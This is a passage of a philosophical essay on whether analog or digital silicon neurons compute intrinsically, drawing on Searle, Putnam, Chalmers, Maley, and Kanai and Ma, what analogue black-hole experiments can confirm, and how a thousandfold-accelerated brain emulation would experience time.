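In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that a computer really runs its program and denied only that running it produces understanding. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he withdrew that assumption, arguing that physics alone doesn't make anything a computer and that someone has to treat its physical states as symbols. If he is right, an analog neuron may have an advantage over a digital one that is unrelated to accuracy, because its voltage seems to have its effects whether or not anyone interprets it.

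Searle starts from Alan Turing's definition of a computing machine, which rewrites 0s and 1s according to rules. A home computer physically contains voltages rather than 0s and 1s, and engineers decide which voltage counts as a 1. The philosopher Ned Block describes logic gates that use 4 and 7 volts, and says cats, mice and cheese would do as well. Defenders of the computer model of the mind see nothing odd in this, since a carburettor can be made of brass or steel. Searle replies that a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so it can't be made of pigeons, whereas a computer needs only states that someone can label 0 and 1.

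Almost everything has such states. A wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. Searle wrote that, on the textbook definition, "the wall behind my back is right now implementing the Wordstar program". A big enough wall would also run any program that the brain runs. Philosophers call this a triviality argument because, if everything runs every program, the claim that the brain runs one is trivial.

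Searle also concluded that computation is observer-relative, and he compared computers to chairs. An explorer might find a rock shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for people who use it as one. A heart, by contrast, pumps blood whatever anyone thinks of it.

### A rock that fires like a neuron

Hilary Putnam had argued for a similar conclusion in much more detail in 1988. Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's method in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* and then tries to refute it. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam claimed that every ordinary object open to its surroundings runs every automaton that takes no input. He relied on the principle that the complete physical state of such an object never repeats, because radiation from natural clocks always reaches it.

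A small example uses a crude neuron that switches between quiet and firing every minute, and a rock that warms up in the sun.

| Time | Temperature of the rock (°C) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | 15.0 to 15.2 | Quiet |
| 12:01–12:02 | 15.2 to 15.5 | Firing |
| 12:02–12:03 | 15.5 to 15.7 | Quiet |
| 12:03–12:04 | 15.7 to 15.9 | Firing |

We can define "quiet" as any temperature in the first or third range, and "firing" as any temperature in the second or fourth. The rock then goes through the same states as the automaton, in the same order. To make it run a different automaton, we only have to group the temperatures differently. Putnam grouped states in the same way, but he used the rock's complete physical state instead of its temperature, and his example ran for seven minutes.

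The definitions look contrived, and some critics reject them for that reason. Chalmers does not, because he sees no objective way to separate natural groupings from unnatural ones. He also rejects the complaint that the labels change with time. "Quiet" means the same two temperature ranges throughout, and we used the clock only to pick them.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that the table records only a single run, while an automaton's rule also covers what would happen in other circumstances. If a cloud had covered the sun when the rock was at 15.3 degrees, the rock might have stayed at that temperature for an hour, and so remained in the "firing" state when the rule required it to become quiet. Many automata also have states that a given run never reaches, and the table leaves those out.

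Putnam's argument can survive this with some repairs, which Chalmers himself supplies. Suppose the object contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states regardless of outside conditions, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone leaves it. The clock makes the transitions dependable, and each dial position provides a new sequence to label with states that the actual run missed. Any object with both parts runs every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers accepts this result and concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since each can only follow a fixed sequence of states.

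A neuron does take input. Suppose the rule is now that the neuron fires in the next minute if it receives a pulse in this one, and otherwise stays quiet. If pulses arrived in the first and third minutes, the labels in the table are still correct. Without the first pulse, the neuron should have stayed quiet from 12:01 to 12:02. But pulses don't affect the rock, so it would still have warmed to between 15.2 and 15.5 degrees, which we labelled "firing", and broken the rule.

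Even this test accepts some odd cases. An object might keep a permanent record of every input, for instance as scratches on its surface. Each history of inputs puts it in a different state, so we can label each state with whatever the automaton would have done after that history. If the object also has a dial and produces the right outputs, it passes. An object of this kind that always outputs zero would then count as running a program that tests numbers for primality and outputs zero either way.

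This is why Chalmers describes a mind's organisation as many separate parts linked by rules that must hold for every combination of the parts' states. A list of scratches does not behave like billions of neurons that affect one another separately. Someone could still satisfy the rules by making every part store a copy of all the others, but a system with three parts would then triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such a system would meet his definition and thinks it shouldn't, so the definition needs a further condition, which he leaves to future work.

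Searle's wall almost certainly fails the test, since its molecules would not have responded to a different keystroke as WordStar would. Chalmers accepts only a weak kind of observer-relativity. Most objects run several simple automata at once, and an observer chooses which one to describe, but whether the object runs that automaton is a matter of fact. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, thinks this leaves a problem, because one system may run several complex automata at once and so, on the computational view, have several different minds. Chalmers accepts this possibility for a computer running two sophisticated programs.

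Searle expected this kind of reply and granted that a stricter definition of computation, with causal relations between program states, could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar. But he thought computation would still depend on an observer, because a physical state becomes a computational state only when someone gives it a computational role. The triviality argument is therefore separate from the claim of observer-relativity, and Chalmers's reply is much more effective against the triviality argument.

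### Voltages that need no code

The second claim might not apply to an analog neuron either. Its voltage is an analog representation in Maley's sense, in which more of the physical quantity means more of what it stands for. Maley developed this account from a 1971 proposal by the philosopher David Lewis. His 2026 preprint, *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, gives thermometers and hourglasses as simple cases. The liquid in a thermometer stands higher when the air is warmer.

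Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, describes an electronic version that predicts how a mass on a spring will move. The equation is

x″ + 3x′ + 16x = y

where x is the position of the mass in metres, x′ its velocity, x″ its acceleration and y the applied force in newtons. The machine consists of circuits that add, multiply and integrate voltages. One voltage starts at 2 volts, because the mass starts at 2 metres, and a constant −80 volts stands for a force of −80 newtons. The first voltage swings past its final value, oscillates a little and settles at −5 volts, where 16x balances y. The mass does the same in metres.

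Maley denies that being analog means being continuous. Engineers built sudden changes into analog computers to imitate things like the slack between two gears. Many silicon neurons reset their voltage abruptly after a spike, but on Maley's account this doesn't make them digital.

*How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) compares how analog and digital computers represent the number 86. An analog computer can use one circuit element at 86 volts. A digital computer uses several elements, with 5 volts for each 1 and zero for each 0. As with the six-bit weights on BrainScaleS-2, those voltages don't rise in step with the number, so someone who didn't know the code couldn't tell from them which of two numbers was larger.

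The same work requires a computation to change the property that does the representing. Maley's spring computer and the silicon neuron both meet this requirement, since both change voltages. In the spring computer, a voltage stands for a position only because people decided that it would, whereas in the neuron it stands for the voltage of the modelled membrane. When that membrane becomes more positive, the capacitor does too, and its leak current changes as the membrane's would, without anyone having to choose a code. In Searle's terms, the analog neuron belongs with carburettors, which qualify by their physical effects.

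### The choices that remain

People who build and use analog neurons nevertheless make several choices about how to read them. The designers of the 1991 silicon neuron read its enlarged voltage range by the rule

cell voltage = (chip voltage − 2.5 volts) / 10

At 1.8 volts, this gives −70 mV, the voltage of a cell at rest. Abu-Hassan and colleagues used a different scale, on which 1.8 volts is the top of the range and represents the peak of a spike. The same voltage therefore represents opposite states on the two chips. Maley notes that users of analog computers had to choose scales like these all the time. If a problem contained the value 700, they might represent it with 7 volts and multiply the result by 100 afterwards.

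Someone also decides which voltages to read, since not every capacitor in the 1991 neuron represents the membrane. In Hynna and Boahen's channel circuit, the capacitor's voltage represents the logarithm of the fraction of open gates, so an observer who read it as the fraction itself would get the wrong numbers.

Time needs a scale as well. A circuit with a time constant of 10 microseconds emulates a membrane with a time constant of 10 milliseconds at a speed-up factor of 1,000, or 1 millisecond at a factor of 100. If the circuit fires every 50 microseconds, it emulates a cell that fires 20 times per second at the first factor and 200 times per second at the second. Nothing in the circuit favours either factor. The physics of BrainScaleS-2 fixes how fast its voltages change, but its speed-up factor of 1,000 depends on what its users compare it to.

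These choices are less damaging than the ones Putnam needed. We had to group the rock's temperatures by hand, range by range, to get the desired sequence. An analog neuron needs a scale and an offset for its voltage and one factor for time, and these settle every reading for any input in its working range. The neuron's behaviour also restricts the choices. A passive resistor and capacitor still obey the membrane equation if we reverse the sign of every voltage and current, but a spiking circuit does not, because its extra current grows in only one direction.

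But a digital chip also limits how it can be interpreted. Take a gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high. If high means 1, it is an AND gate. If high means 0, its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, which makes it an OR gate. An observer can choose either interpretation, but can't interpret it as a gate that ignores its second input. Changing a stored bit changes what the chip does next, just as adding charge to a capacitor changes what an analog neuron does. The causal structure of a digital chip is as physical as that of an analog neuron, even though the chip's voltages do not rise and fall with the numbers they encode.

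### If only the voltages matter

A defender of analog neurons could answer that a mind depends on the membrane-like voltages themselves, and that a digital chip has the wrong voltages. This would be a clear difference, but it would make the claim about electricity rather than computation, which Chalmers and most other functionalists understand as a pattern that many materials can share.

Maley would resist this way of putting it. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the material that carries out the procedure. In *The Physicality of Representation*, Maley (2021) argues that if neural computation is analog, Marr's three levels reduce to two, because an analog system has no level of representation apart from its physical medium. On this view, a process can depend essentially on real voltages and still be computation. But calling it computation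 then means giving up medium independence, which made the idea attractive to people who hope to move a mind from one material to another.

*Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) describes an experiment with five simulated neurons that shows how much this choice matters. Green light activated two inputs and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light activated at most one input and made a single neuron fire. The experimenters recorded every neuron's voltage under green light, then replayed the recording through a simulated voltage clamp, which compares each neuron's voltage with its recorded value and injects current only when the two differ.

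When they showed the green light again with the clamp on, the neurons drove one another exactly as before, so the clamp injected no current. Yet the network could no longer respond differently to red light, because the clamp would have forced it through the green pattern. By Chalmers's test, it no longer ran the original computation. The paper calls the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" and draws a paradox from it: if consciousness depends on computation, a device that does nothing to the brain's activity can change or abolish consciousness.

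Functionalists can accept this strange consequence, since the clamp changes what the network would do. Someone who cares only about voltages avoids it, because the voltages are the same with or without the clamp. But another version of the replay is a problem for that person. It ignores all signals between the neurons and imposes the recorded voltages, which five separate capacitors fed from a recording would also have. To exclude the capacitors, a defender of analog neurons has to require that the neurons' own currents produce the voltages. The feedback loop in a silicon neuron meets that requirement, and so do the neurons under the idle clamp.

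### Simulation, implementation and realization

Kanai and Ma offer a way to distinguish causal structures that belong to a system from those that exist only in an observer's description. They define three relations. One system externally simulates another if an observer interprets its states as the other's states. A system implements a computation if its states change as the computation requires for all relevant inputs and disturbances, not only on one recorded run. A system intrinsically realizes the computation if the states are also its own, meaning that each one affects what the system does next and is not a grouping that an observer devised to make the match work.

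Their toy example has two variables, x and y, each 0 or 1, and an input u. At every step the new x is the old y, and the new y is 1 if exactly one of the old x and u is 1. The output is x. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1 and then 0, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the outputs are 0, 0, 1.

A machine with one register for each variable realizes this system. Setting the y register to 0 after the first step changes the next output from 1 to 0. A lookup table that lists the right output for every series of inputs gives the same outputs, but no part of it plays the role of y, so there is nothing to set. An observer could label certain entries y, but the label would not give them that role.

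Kanai and Ma apply a related condition to idle machinery. A part counts only if it helps produce the present state, so spare equipment that would have acted in other circumstances does not count. It is unclear whether the idle clamp counts, since it continuously measures every voltage but passes no current.

### One analog and one digital neuron

An analog neuron with a 10-microsecond time constant externally simulates a cortical cell as soon as a researcher reads its microseconds as milliseconds. Within its working range, it also implements the cell's equation, since a larger input would have raised its voltage further. It has a good claim to intrinsic realization too, because adding charge to the capacitor changes the leak current and makes the next spike come earlier, whatever anyone calls the voltage. Kanai and Ma require intrinsic structure to stay the same when someone relabels the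 variables, which rules out the voltage's scale and offset. The same reasoning should rule out the speed-up factor. The circuit therefore has a leak, a threshold and the ratios between its durations in its own right, but not a resting voltage of −70 mV or a time constant of 10 milliseconds.

The formal theory fits the analog neuron less well than this suggests. Kanai and Ma worked it out only for systems with finitely many states, discrete time steps and no randomness, in which the present state and the input determine the next state. Suppose we divide the circuit's voltage into 1 mV ranges, treat each range as a state, and give the circuit no input. After a tenth of a time constant, a voltage of 5.1 mV above rest falls to 4.6 mV, while 5.9 mV falls to 5.3 mV. Both voltages started in the range from 5 to 6 mV but ended in different ranges, so the ranges don't qualify as states under the theory.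 Treating every exact voltage as a state would avoid this problem, but there are infinitely many voltages, and noise disturbs them all.

A digital neuron satisfies these formal conditions more easily. A chip can store the neuron's voltage above rest in a dedicated register and multiply it at each step by 0.990, the factor NEST uses for the cortical model. Such a chip externally simulates a cell because its users read the register as millivolts, and it implements the update rule because the rule holds for any input. For example, switching on a bit worth 8 mV adds 7.92 mV to the next value, provided no spike follows. The digital neuron then resembles the register machine in the toy example, and the case that it realizes its update rule is as strong as the case that the analog neuron realizes its equation.

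The claim is weaker when the same program runs on an ordinary computer, where one processor updates thousands of neurons in turn. Kanai and Ma leave open whether a stored-program computer realizes the relevant structure, because the answer depends on which level of its organisation counts, and they have no rule for choosing one. Chalmers wants each part of an automaton to have its own region, so he has a similar difficulty with computers that move a value from one part of memory to another. He suggests describing such a machine as running a more complicated automaton related to the original.

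Searle's wall example doesn't undermine either the analog or the simulated neuron, because both would respond correctly to inputs they never received. His claim of observer-relativity still applies when people say that the analog neuron represents a cortical cell at −70 mV, sped up a thousandfold, and it would also apply if they said that the circuit computes. Searle says that a nail does not compute how far to go into a board, and he could say the same of a capacitor. But a silicon neuron does not have to compute anything to have a voltage and a leak. If those are among the causal powers that produce a mind, the neuron has them without an interpreter, but whether they are depends on how brains produce minds.

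The objection has more force against the digital neuron. Its register represents 10 mV only under a code, and no voltage in the chip plays the membrane's electrical role. The digital neuron does share a pattern of cause and effect with the cell. Searle accepts that such patterns exist, and grants that someone might find events in his own brain that match the workings of a text editor. But he denies that the pattern can do anything beyond what the material already does, and concludes that "without the homunculus there is no computation, just an electronic circuit", where the homunculus is whoever interprets the circuit. Chalmers, like Kanai and Ma, replies that the pattern is really in the circuit. The tests with changed inputs and altered registers support this reply, but they cannot establish that the pattern is enough for a mind.

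## Acoustic black holes: what a physical analogue can confirm about its target

A silicon neuron shares some patterns of cause and effect with a living cell, and tests that vary the inputs can show which ones. It is harder to establish whether it shares anything else. Physicists have a similar problem with black holes. They can't experiment on a black hole, so they experiment on a fluid that obeys the same equation, a method called analogue simulation. Philosophers of science disagree about whether the results are evidence about real black holes, and their arguments also apply to chips and brains.

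### A horizon for sound

A black hole's gravity is so strong that light can't escape from inside its boundary, the horizon. In 1974, Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should still give off faint heat radiation. In a rough picture, pairs of particles constantly appear and vanish in empty space, and at the horizon one can fall in while the other escapes. Larger black holes emit colder radiation. One with the Sun's mass would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a kelvin, while the microwave radiation that fills space is at 2.7 kelvin. Physics World's *Thermal spectrum of analogue black hole* (2019) explains that every known black hole is colder than this background, so the radiation it absorbs masks any it emits.

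In 1981, the physicist William Unruh suggested looking for the same effect in a fluid. Sound travels at a speed c relative to the fluid. Where the flow speed v is lower than c, sound can travel upstream. Where v is higher than c, the flow sweeps all sound downstream, so sound from there cannot get back past the point where the two speeds are equal, which is a horizon for sound.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, set out the mathematics. They start from the equations for the fluid's density, pressure and velocity, and split each quantity into a steady background and a small disturbance. Keeping only the terms proportional to the disturbance leaves a wave equation for sound. It has the same form as the equation for a field in curved spacetime, with a set of coefficients, called the metric, that determines where waves can go. Apart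 from its sign and a common factor, the coefficient for time is

sound in the fluid: c² − v²

light near a black hole: c₀² − 2GM/r

Here c₀ is the speed of light, G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the black hole's mass and r is the distance from its centre. The expressions match if c stands for c₀ and the fluid flows inward at a speed of √(2GM/r). They equal zero at the horizon, which for sound is where v equals c and for a black hole with the Sun's mass is about 3 kilometres from the centre.

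Hawking's derivation needs a quantum field and a horizon but doesn't use Einstein's equations for how matter curves spacetime, so it also works for the fluid. The acoustic horizon should emit phonons, the smallest units of sound, at a temperature T given by

k_B T = (ħ/2π) × d(v − c)/dx

where k_B and ħ are the Boltzmann and reduced Planck constants. The derivative, taken at the horizon, measures how abruptly the flow overtakes the speed of sound. A more abrupt change gives hotter radiation.

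### Two experiments with cold rubidium

In *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement* (2015, published in *Nature Physics* in 2016), Steinhauer claimed to have detected this radiation in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas of atoms so cold that they behave as a single quantum fluid. A narrow laser beam held the rubidium atoms in a thin line, and a second laser created a sharp drop in energy that moved along the line. Relative to the drop, the atoms approached at 0.24 millimetres per second, below the local speed of sound of 0.57. Beyond it, they flowed at 1.02 millimetres per second, above the local speed of sound of 0.25.

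Steinhauer looked for the phonons by photographing the atoms' density. If the horizon emits phonons in pairs, a density fluctuation outside it should accompany one inside, where the partner phonon has travelled. He repeated the experiment 4,600 times over six days and compared the densities at every pair of points. The correlations formed a band that started at the horizon, as theory predicted. From the number of phonons outside, he inferred a temperature of 1.2 nanokelvin (nK), or billionths of a kelvin.

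He also reported that the high-energy pairs were entangled, meaning they were more strongly correlated than classical physics allows. If each side has n phonons on average, the square of the correlation can be at most n² in classical statistics and n(n + 1) in quantum theory, or 0.25 and 0.75 when n is 0.5. The low-energy pairs did not exceed the classical limit.

Leonhardt (2016), in *Questioning the recent observation of quantum Hawking radiation*, raised several objections to Steinhauer's analysis. Steinhauer had published phonon numbers for only one side of the horizon and assumed that the other side had the same number, which is part of what Hawking's theory predicts. He had also analysed the correlations only along the expected band, without showing how they compared with the background. Some of the correlations appeared at wavelengths where the measured number of phonons was zero within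 the margin of error. Leonhardt calculated that including all the uncertainties reduced the evidence for entanglement from Steinhauer's 5.7 standard deviations to about one. Steinhauer also hadn't reported how steeply the flow speed changed at the horizon, so nobody could check the temperature against the formula.

In *Response to version 2 of the note*, Steinhauer (2016) answered that a number consistent with zero need not be zero, and that Leonhardt had, in one calculation, replaced most of the measured wave widths with zeros. He also said Leonhardt had greatly exaggerated the uncertainty in the wavelengths, which depend on the camera's pixels. These replies address the statistics better than the missing comparison with the formula. Steinhauer's group later accepted that the spectrum as a whole was not thermal and that no single temperature described it.

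Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) made the comparison with a new experiment in *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature*, using 8,000 atoms and repeating the experiment 7,400 times. *Nature* published the results in 2019. They deliberately made the radiation colder to bring the analogy with light closer. Light in a vacuum has only one speed, whereas short sound waves in a condensate travel faster than long ones. Colder radiation consists mostly of long waves, which all travel at nearly the same speed.

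They used the density of the atoms to calculate how the flow speed and the speed of sound changed at the horizon. The formula gave a temperature of 0.35 nK, which corresponds to v − c rising by about 0.29 millimetres per second for each micrometre. They measured the correlations between phonon pairs separately, and these matched a thermal spectrum at 0.35 nK with no adjustable parameters. According to Physics World, the team had made 21 improvements to the apparatus. Leonhardt, who had called the 2016 result a statistical artefact, told the magazine he was convinced by the new one.

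The team then followed the radiation over time. *Spontaneous Hawking radiation and beyond* (2019) reports that it built up, stayed roughly constant for a while, and changed when a second horizon formed inside the first. A real black hole should get hotter as it loses mass, but the condensate doesn't reproduce this. *The Infra-Red Road to Quantum Gravity* (2025) argues that such experiments test how quantum fields behave in a given curved spacetime, not how spacetime itself changes. The physicist James Anglin told Physics World that the important mysteries about black holes involve effects that such a clean experiment leaves out, including whether emitting radiation makes them shrink.

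### The case for confirmation

In 2017, the philosophers Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued that experiments of this type could confirm that real black holes radiate. Their argument, as quoted by Crowther and colleagues, starts from two models, one of the fluid and one of the black hole. Each is accurate enough under certain conditions, and the two have the same mathematical form. Experimenters can observe the fluid's radiation but not the black hole's. If they find radiation in the fluid, they can infer from the shared form that the black hole radiates too.

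Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg required both a shared form and evidence from outside the models that the differences between the two systems don't matter. The most worrying difference is at very short distances. If we trace Hawking radiation back towards the horizon, its wavelength becomes so short that physicists expect their present theories to fail. The fluid equations for sound also fail once the wavelength approaches the spacing of the atoms.

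In 2005, Unruh and Ralf Schützhold calculated that, under certain conditions, the radiation hardly depends on what happens at these short wavelengths. Physicists call such independence from microscopic detail universality. Experiments can also support it, because water, glass and cold rubidium have very different microscopic structures. If horizons in all of them radiate as predicted, microscopic structure probably makes little difference to the radiation.

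The experimental evidence for this was patchy at the time. Leonhardt notes that an early claim based on laser pulses in glass was inconsistent with theory, and that waves in a water tank scattered in much the same way with and without a horizon. He was more impressed by a 2016 experiment in which ripples on flowing water showed the expected correlations. But Crowther and colleagues point out that water can show only stimulated radiation, which incoming waves trigger, whereas a black hole's radiation would have to arise spontaneously.

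With Stephan Hartmann, the three philosophers gave a mathematical version of their argument in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016). It uses Bayesian probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Detecting the radiation in a fluid makes the fluid model more credible.
2. This makes it more likely that the effect is universal.
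3. Universality in turn makes it more likely that the black-hole model is accurate.

Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the effect is universal. She gives the black-hole model an 80 percent chance of being accurate if the effect is universal and a 40 percent chance if it isn't, so her overall confidence in the model is 60 percent. For brevity, we combine the first two steps and suppose that a fluid experiment succeeds 80 percent of the time if the effect is universal and 50 percent of the time if it isn't. One success raises the probability of universality to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 percent. Her confidence in the model then rises to 0.62 × 80 + 0.38 × 40, or about 65 percent.

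Successes in five different fluids would raise her confidence in the black-hole model to about 77 percent, if the results are linked only through universality. Further successes could never raise it above 80 percent, which is how confident she would be if she were certain that the effect is universal. In *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016), Thébault suggested that enough different experiments could provide conclusive support. In this example, they could do so only if being certain of universality would leave her almost certain of the model.

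### The missing look at a black hole

Crowther and colleagues object that this reasoning assumes what it is supposed to prove. Hawking radiation follows from a model that combines quantum field theory with a fixed curved spacetime. If that model accurately describes black holes, they radiate. But nobody has tested the model on a black hole, and the other evidence for it is indirect. Physicists wanted to detect Hawking radiation partly to find out whether the model applies.

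Crowther and colleagues distinguish the claim that anything the model accurately describes will radiate, whatever it is made of, from the claim that actual black holes radiate. Fluid experiments can support the first claim, but they deny that these experiments provide any evidence for the second.

Crowther and colleagues make the same objection to the Bayesian version. In the example, the fluid experiments affect the physicist's view of black holes only because she gave the model an 80 percent chance in one case and 40 percent in the other. A sceptic who thinks we can learn nothing about black holes from fluids would use 60 percent in both cases, and his confidence would stay there after any number of experiments. If the two figures differ, they complain, enough laboratory work could make us ever more certain about black holes "without ever looking at a black hole".

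This shows that the argument can't persuade someone who rejects its starting assumptions, but that is true of any Bayesian argument. Crowther and colleagues accept that the Bayesian version assumes less than the original. It requires only that universality would make the black-hole model somewhat more likely. There is some reason to think it would. One doubt about Hawking's result was that unknown physics at short wavelengths might cancel the radiation, and the fluids show that a breakdown of the equations at short distances need not have that effect. This makes the doubt less serious, but the model could still be wrong about black holes in other ways. Even the calculations by Unruh and Schützhold assume a preferred frame of reference at short distances, which conflicts with relativity and is unlikely given other experiments.

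*What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) also takes a middle position, arguing that the experiments provide limited but non-negligible evidence. *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026), a thesis on particle production in the early universe, argues that analogue experiments don't need to confirm anything to be useful, and says they shaped its approach to the theory. Crowther and colleagues agree that such experiments are useful, since they can reveal otherwise hidden consequences of a model.

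### What a chip can confirm about a neuron

Silicon neurons are useful in the same way. A chip can show what a neuron model implies, including consequences its designers didn't expect. It can also show that a behaviour survives variation between neurons or depends on it, as the smooth effect of attention on Neurogrid did. But the noise and variation in a chip differ from those in cells, so a behaviour that survives in the chip could still fail in cells.

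In the Neurogrid model of the visual cortex, attention acted only through NMDA receptors. Neurogrid cannot show that the real cortex works this way. If it does, blocking those receptors should remove attention's effect on firing rates, but only an experiment on an animal could test that prediction.

A silicon neuron that duplicates a biological neuron relative to a model doesn't show that the model is true of neurons. This holds even though the chip and the cell share a physical quantity, voltage, as well as the form of an equation, whereas the fluid and the black hole share only the equation's form. It would also hold if physical models can be duplicates of their targets, as *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* suggests they may be.

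Physiologists, unlike astronomers studying black holes, can experiment directly on their target. Crowther and colleagues compare a pendulum with a circuit made of a coil and a capacitor, in which charge flows back and forth much as a pendulum swings. We can learn about the pendulum from the circuit because anyone can measure a pendulum and check that it obeys the same equation. Neurons can be checked in the same way. Hodgkin and Huxley measured the squid axon's currents directly, and researchers have tested circuit equations against rat cells' responses to new inputs. Once such tests support the model, experiments on a chip that implements it become evidence about similar cells under similar conditions.

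Larger targets are harder to measure. An electrode can follow the voltage of one cell precisely, but nobody can do this for all 77,000 neurons under a square millimetre of cortex at once. If a chip emulates the whole patch, physiologists can therefore check many of its predictions only in a sample of cells.

| What researchers want to know about | Measurement in the laboratory system | Measurement in the target |
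|---|---|---|
| Radiation from a black hole | Correlations between phonons in a fluid | None so far |
| Swinging of a pendulum | Current in a circuit | Position of the pendulum |
| Spikes of a neuron | Voltage in a silicon neuron | Voltage in the cell |
| Experience in a brain | No agreed measurement in a chip | Reports and behaviour, but no agreed measurement of experience |

### Why matching voltages cannot confirm an experience

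Steinhauer could detect phonons in his condensate, but there is no agreed way to detect experience in a chip. An analog brain therefore could not serve as a laboratory model of experience as the condensate does for Hawking radiation. The usual argument instead starts from people, who have experiences, and concludes that a machine whose voltages match those in their brains has experiences too.

Crowther and colleagues illustrate their objection with a similar argument. A functionalist gives a 75 percent chance to the claim that anything with a certain functional design is conscious. A dualist, who holds that the mind is not purely physical, gives it 1 percent. They then observe thousands of conscious people. If each observation slightly raised the probability of the claim, the dualist would eventually have to accept that the population of China, organised in the right way, could be conscious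 as a whole. The dualist would object that observing people doesn't test whether a population could be conscious. Measuring more voltages in a silicon brain has the same weakness. It can make us more certain that the chip shares an electrical pattern with a biological brain, but it can't show whether that pattern is enough for experience.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that experience depends only on what the brain and the chip have in common. This is a universality claim, like the claim that Hawking radiation doesn't depend on microscopic structure. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance is one version of it, if the chip reproduces the brain's organization in enough detail. Searle would reject that principle, and Chirimuuta doubts that any practical chip could reproduce enough of what neurons do.

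The universality of Hawking radiation has better support than the premise that experience would survive the replacement of ions with electrons. Physicists have an equation that predicts the radiation, so they can change the equation's short-wavelength part, calculate whether the radiation survives, and compare the result with fluids in the laboratory. No accepted equation predicts experience from voltages or anything else, so researchers can't do a similar calculation for experience, and the premise depends on thought experiments such as Chalmers's gradual replacement of neurons.

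Asking the machine what it experiences wouldn't settle the matter either. If its voltages match a person's, including in the circuits that control speech, it will say that it sees red whether or not it experiences anything, so its answer adds no evidence beyond the match itself. We trust such reports from other people, but they share both our biology and our electrical patterns, so we don't have to decide which of the two matters for experience.

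## A mind run a thousand times faster

An analog brain could differ from a living one in speed as well as in material. Suppose engineers emulated a whole human brain and divided every duration in it by 1,000, as BrainScaleS-2 does for a few hundred neurons. In one second, the emulation would go through activity that would take the original brain about 17 minutes. In one day, it would go through about 2.7 years of activity, and an 80-year life would take 29 days. We will call the time on a laboratory clock "clock time" and the time the original brain would have needed for the same activity "brain time".

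By Brinz's definition, the fast emulation could duplicate the brain relative to a model that specifies only the ratios between durations, but not relative to one that requires a membrane time constant of 10 milliseconds. To choose between these models, we would have to know how speed affects a mind. The emulation might have no mind, a mind with different experiences, or a mind with the same experiences as the original. In the last case, we still wouldn't know how long those experiences last.

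### Why nobody inside would notice

The emulation goes through the same voltages as the brain, in the same order, if its input also arrives a thousand times faster. Suppose a person hears a tone for half a second and judges its length with the help of a neuron that fires every 50 milliseconds. The neuron fires ten times during the tone. In the emulation, the tone lasts half a millisecond and the neuron fires every 50 microseconds, so it again fires ten times. Any other timing mechanism in the brain also compares one process with another, so the emulated person would report that the tone lasted half a second.

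The match also covers inputs that weren't given. A tone half as long, for example, would have produced five spikes in both cases. The emulation therefore preserves the order of events, their proportions and the way they depend on one another. If experience depends only on these, the emulation preserves it too. *Temporal Consciousness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the common-sense view that a 120-minute film produces a two-hour stream of experience that runs alongside it. For the emulation, the film and the stream would both take 7.2 seconds.

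But some properties change when a process slows down or speeds up. Suber (1989), in *Mind and Baud Rate*, gives the example of a balloon that shrinks when cooling slows the air molecules inside it. ("Baud rate" is his term for how fast a system's parts exchange signals.) Halving the molecules' speed cuts the pressure inside to a quarter. If the pull of the rubber and the pressure of the outside air also fell to a quarter, the balloon would keep its size, but the pressure inside would still be lower. The argument for survival assumes that experience is like the balloon's size, which depends on how the parts balance, rather than its pressure.

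### Keeping pace with the world

The balloon shrinks because the rubber and the outside air don't slow down with the molecules. An emulation connected to the ordinary world would have a similar problem. Dennett (1987) argues in *Fast Thinking* that speed is essential to intelligence because an animal has to respond before its surroundings have changed. He imagines two machines running the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world, and he thinks we might reasonably call it a mind and refuse to call the slow one a mind.

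Dennett argues that if everything that mattered in the environment happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing, so he does not claim that some critical speed creates a mind. Suber replies that this concerns only the external rate a creature needs to survive, and leaves open whether the parts of a brain must also reach some internal rate before there is any experience.

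Dennett's argument counts against a slow mind more than a fast one, because a fast mind can wait for the world. A sentence that takes three seconds to say would last 50 minutes in brain time, though. A musical note of 440 hertz would vibrate less than once every two seconds, far too slowly to sound like a note. In each moment of brain time, a camera would collect only a thousandth of the light that an eye does. Engineers could record the sentence and replay it in three milliseconds, but the emulated person would still wait nearly 50 minutes for the next one. To have the same experiences as a person, the emulation would need surroundings that run at its speed, which in practice means simulated ones.

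Dennett also doubted that electronics could keep up with a brain. If a neuron's behavior depends on rapid events among its molecules, a chip that had to model every molecule might be slower than the cell, even though electronic signals travel much faster than nerve impulses. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that a neuron couldn't exploit the speed of its molecules, because their effects spread too slowly by diffusion. Dennett called his own argument inconclusive, but he was willing to bet that only an organic brain could control a robot as clever as C-3PO from *Star Wars*.

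Digital machines have since simulated a patch of cortex faster than real time, but they used simple model neurons that don't include molecules. The Heidelberg chips also leave out most of a cell's chemistry, so their speed is not evidence that engineers could accelerate a brain if thought depended on that chemistry.

### One step per century

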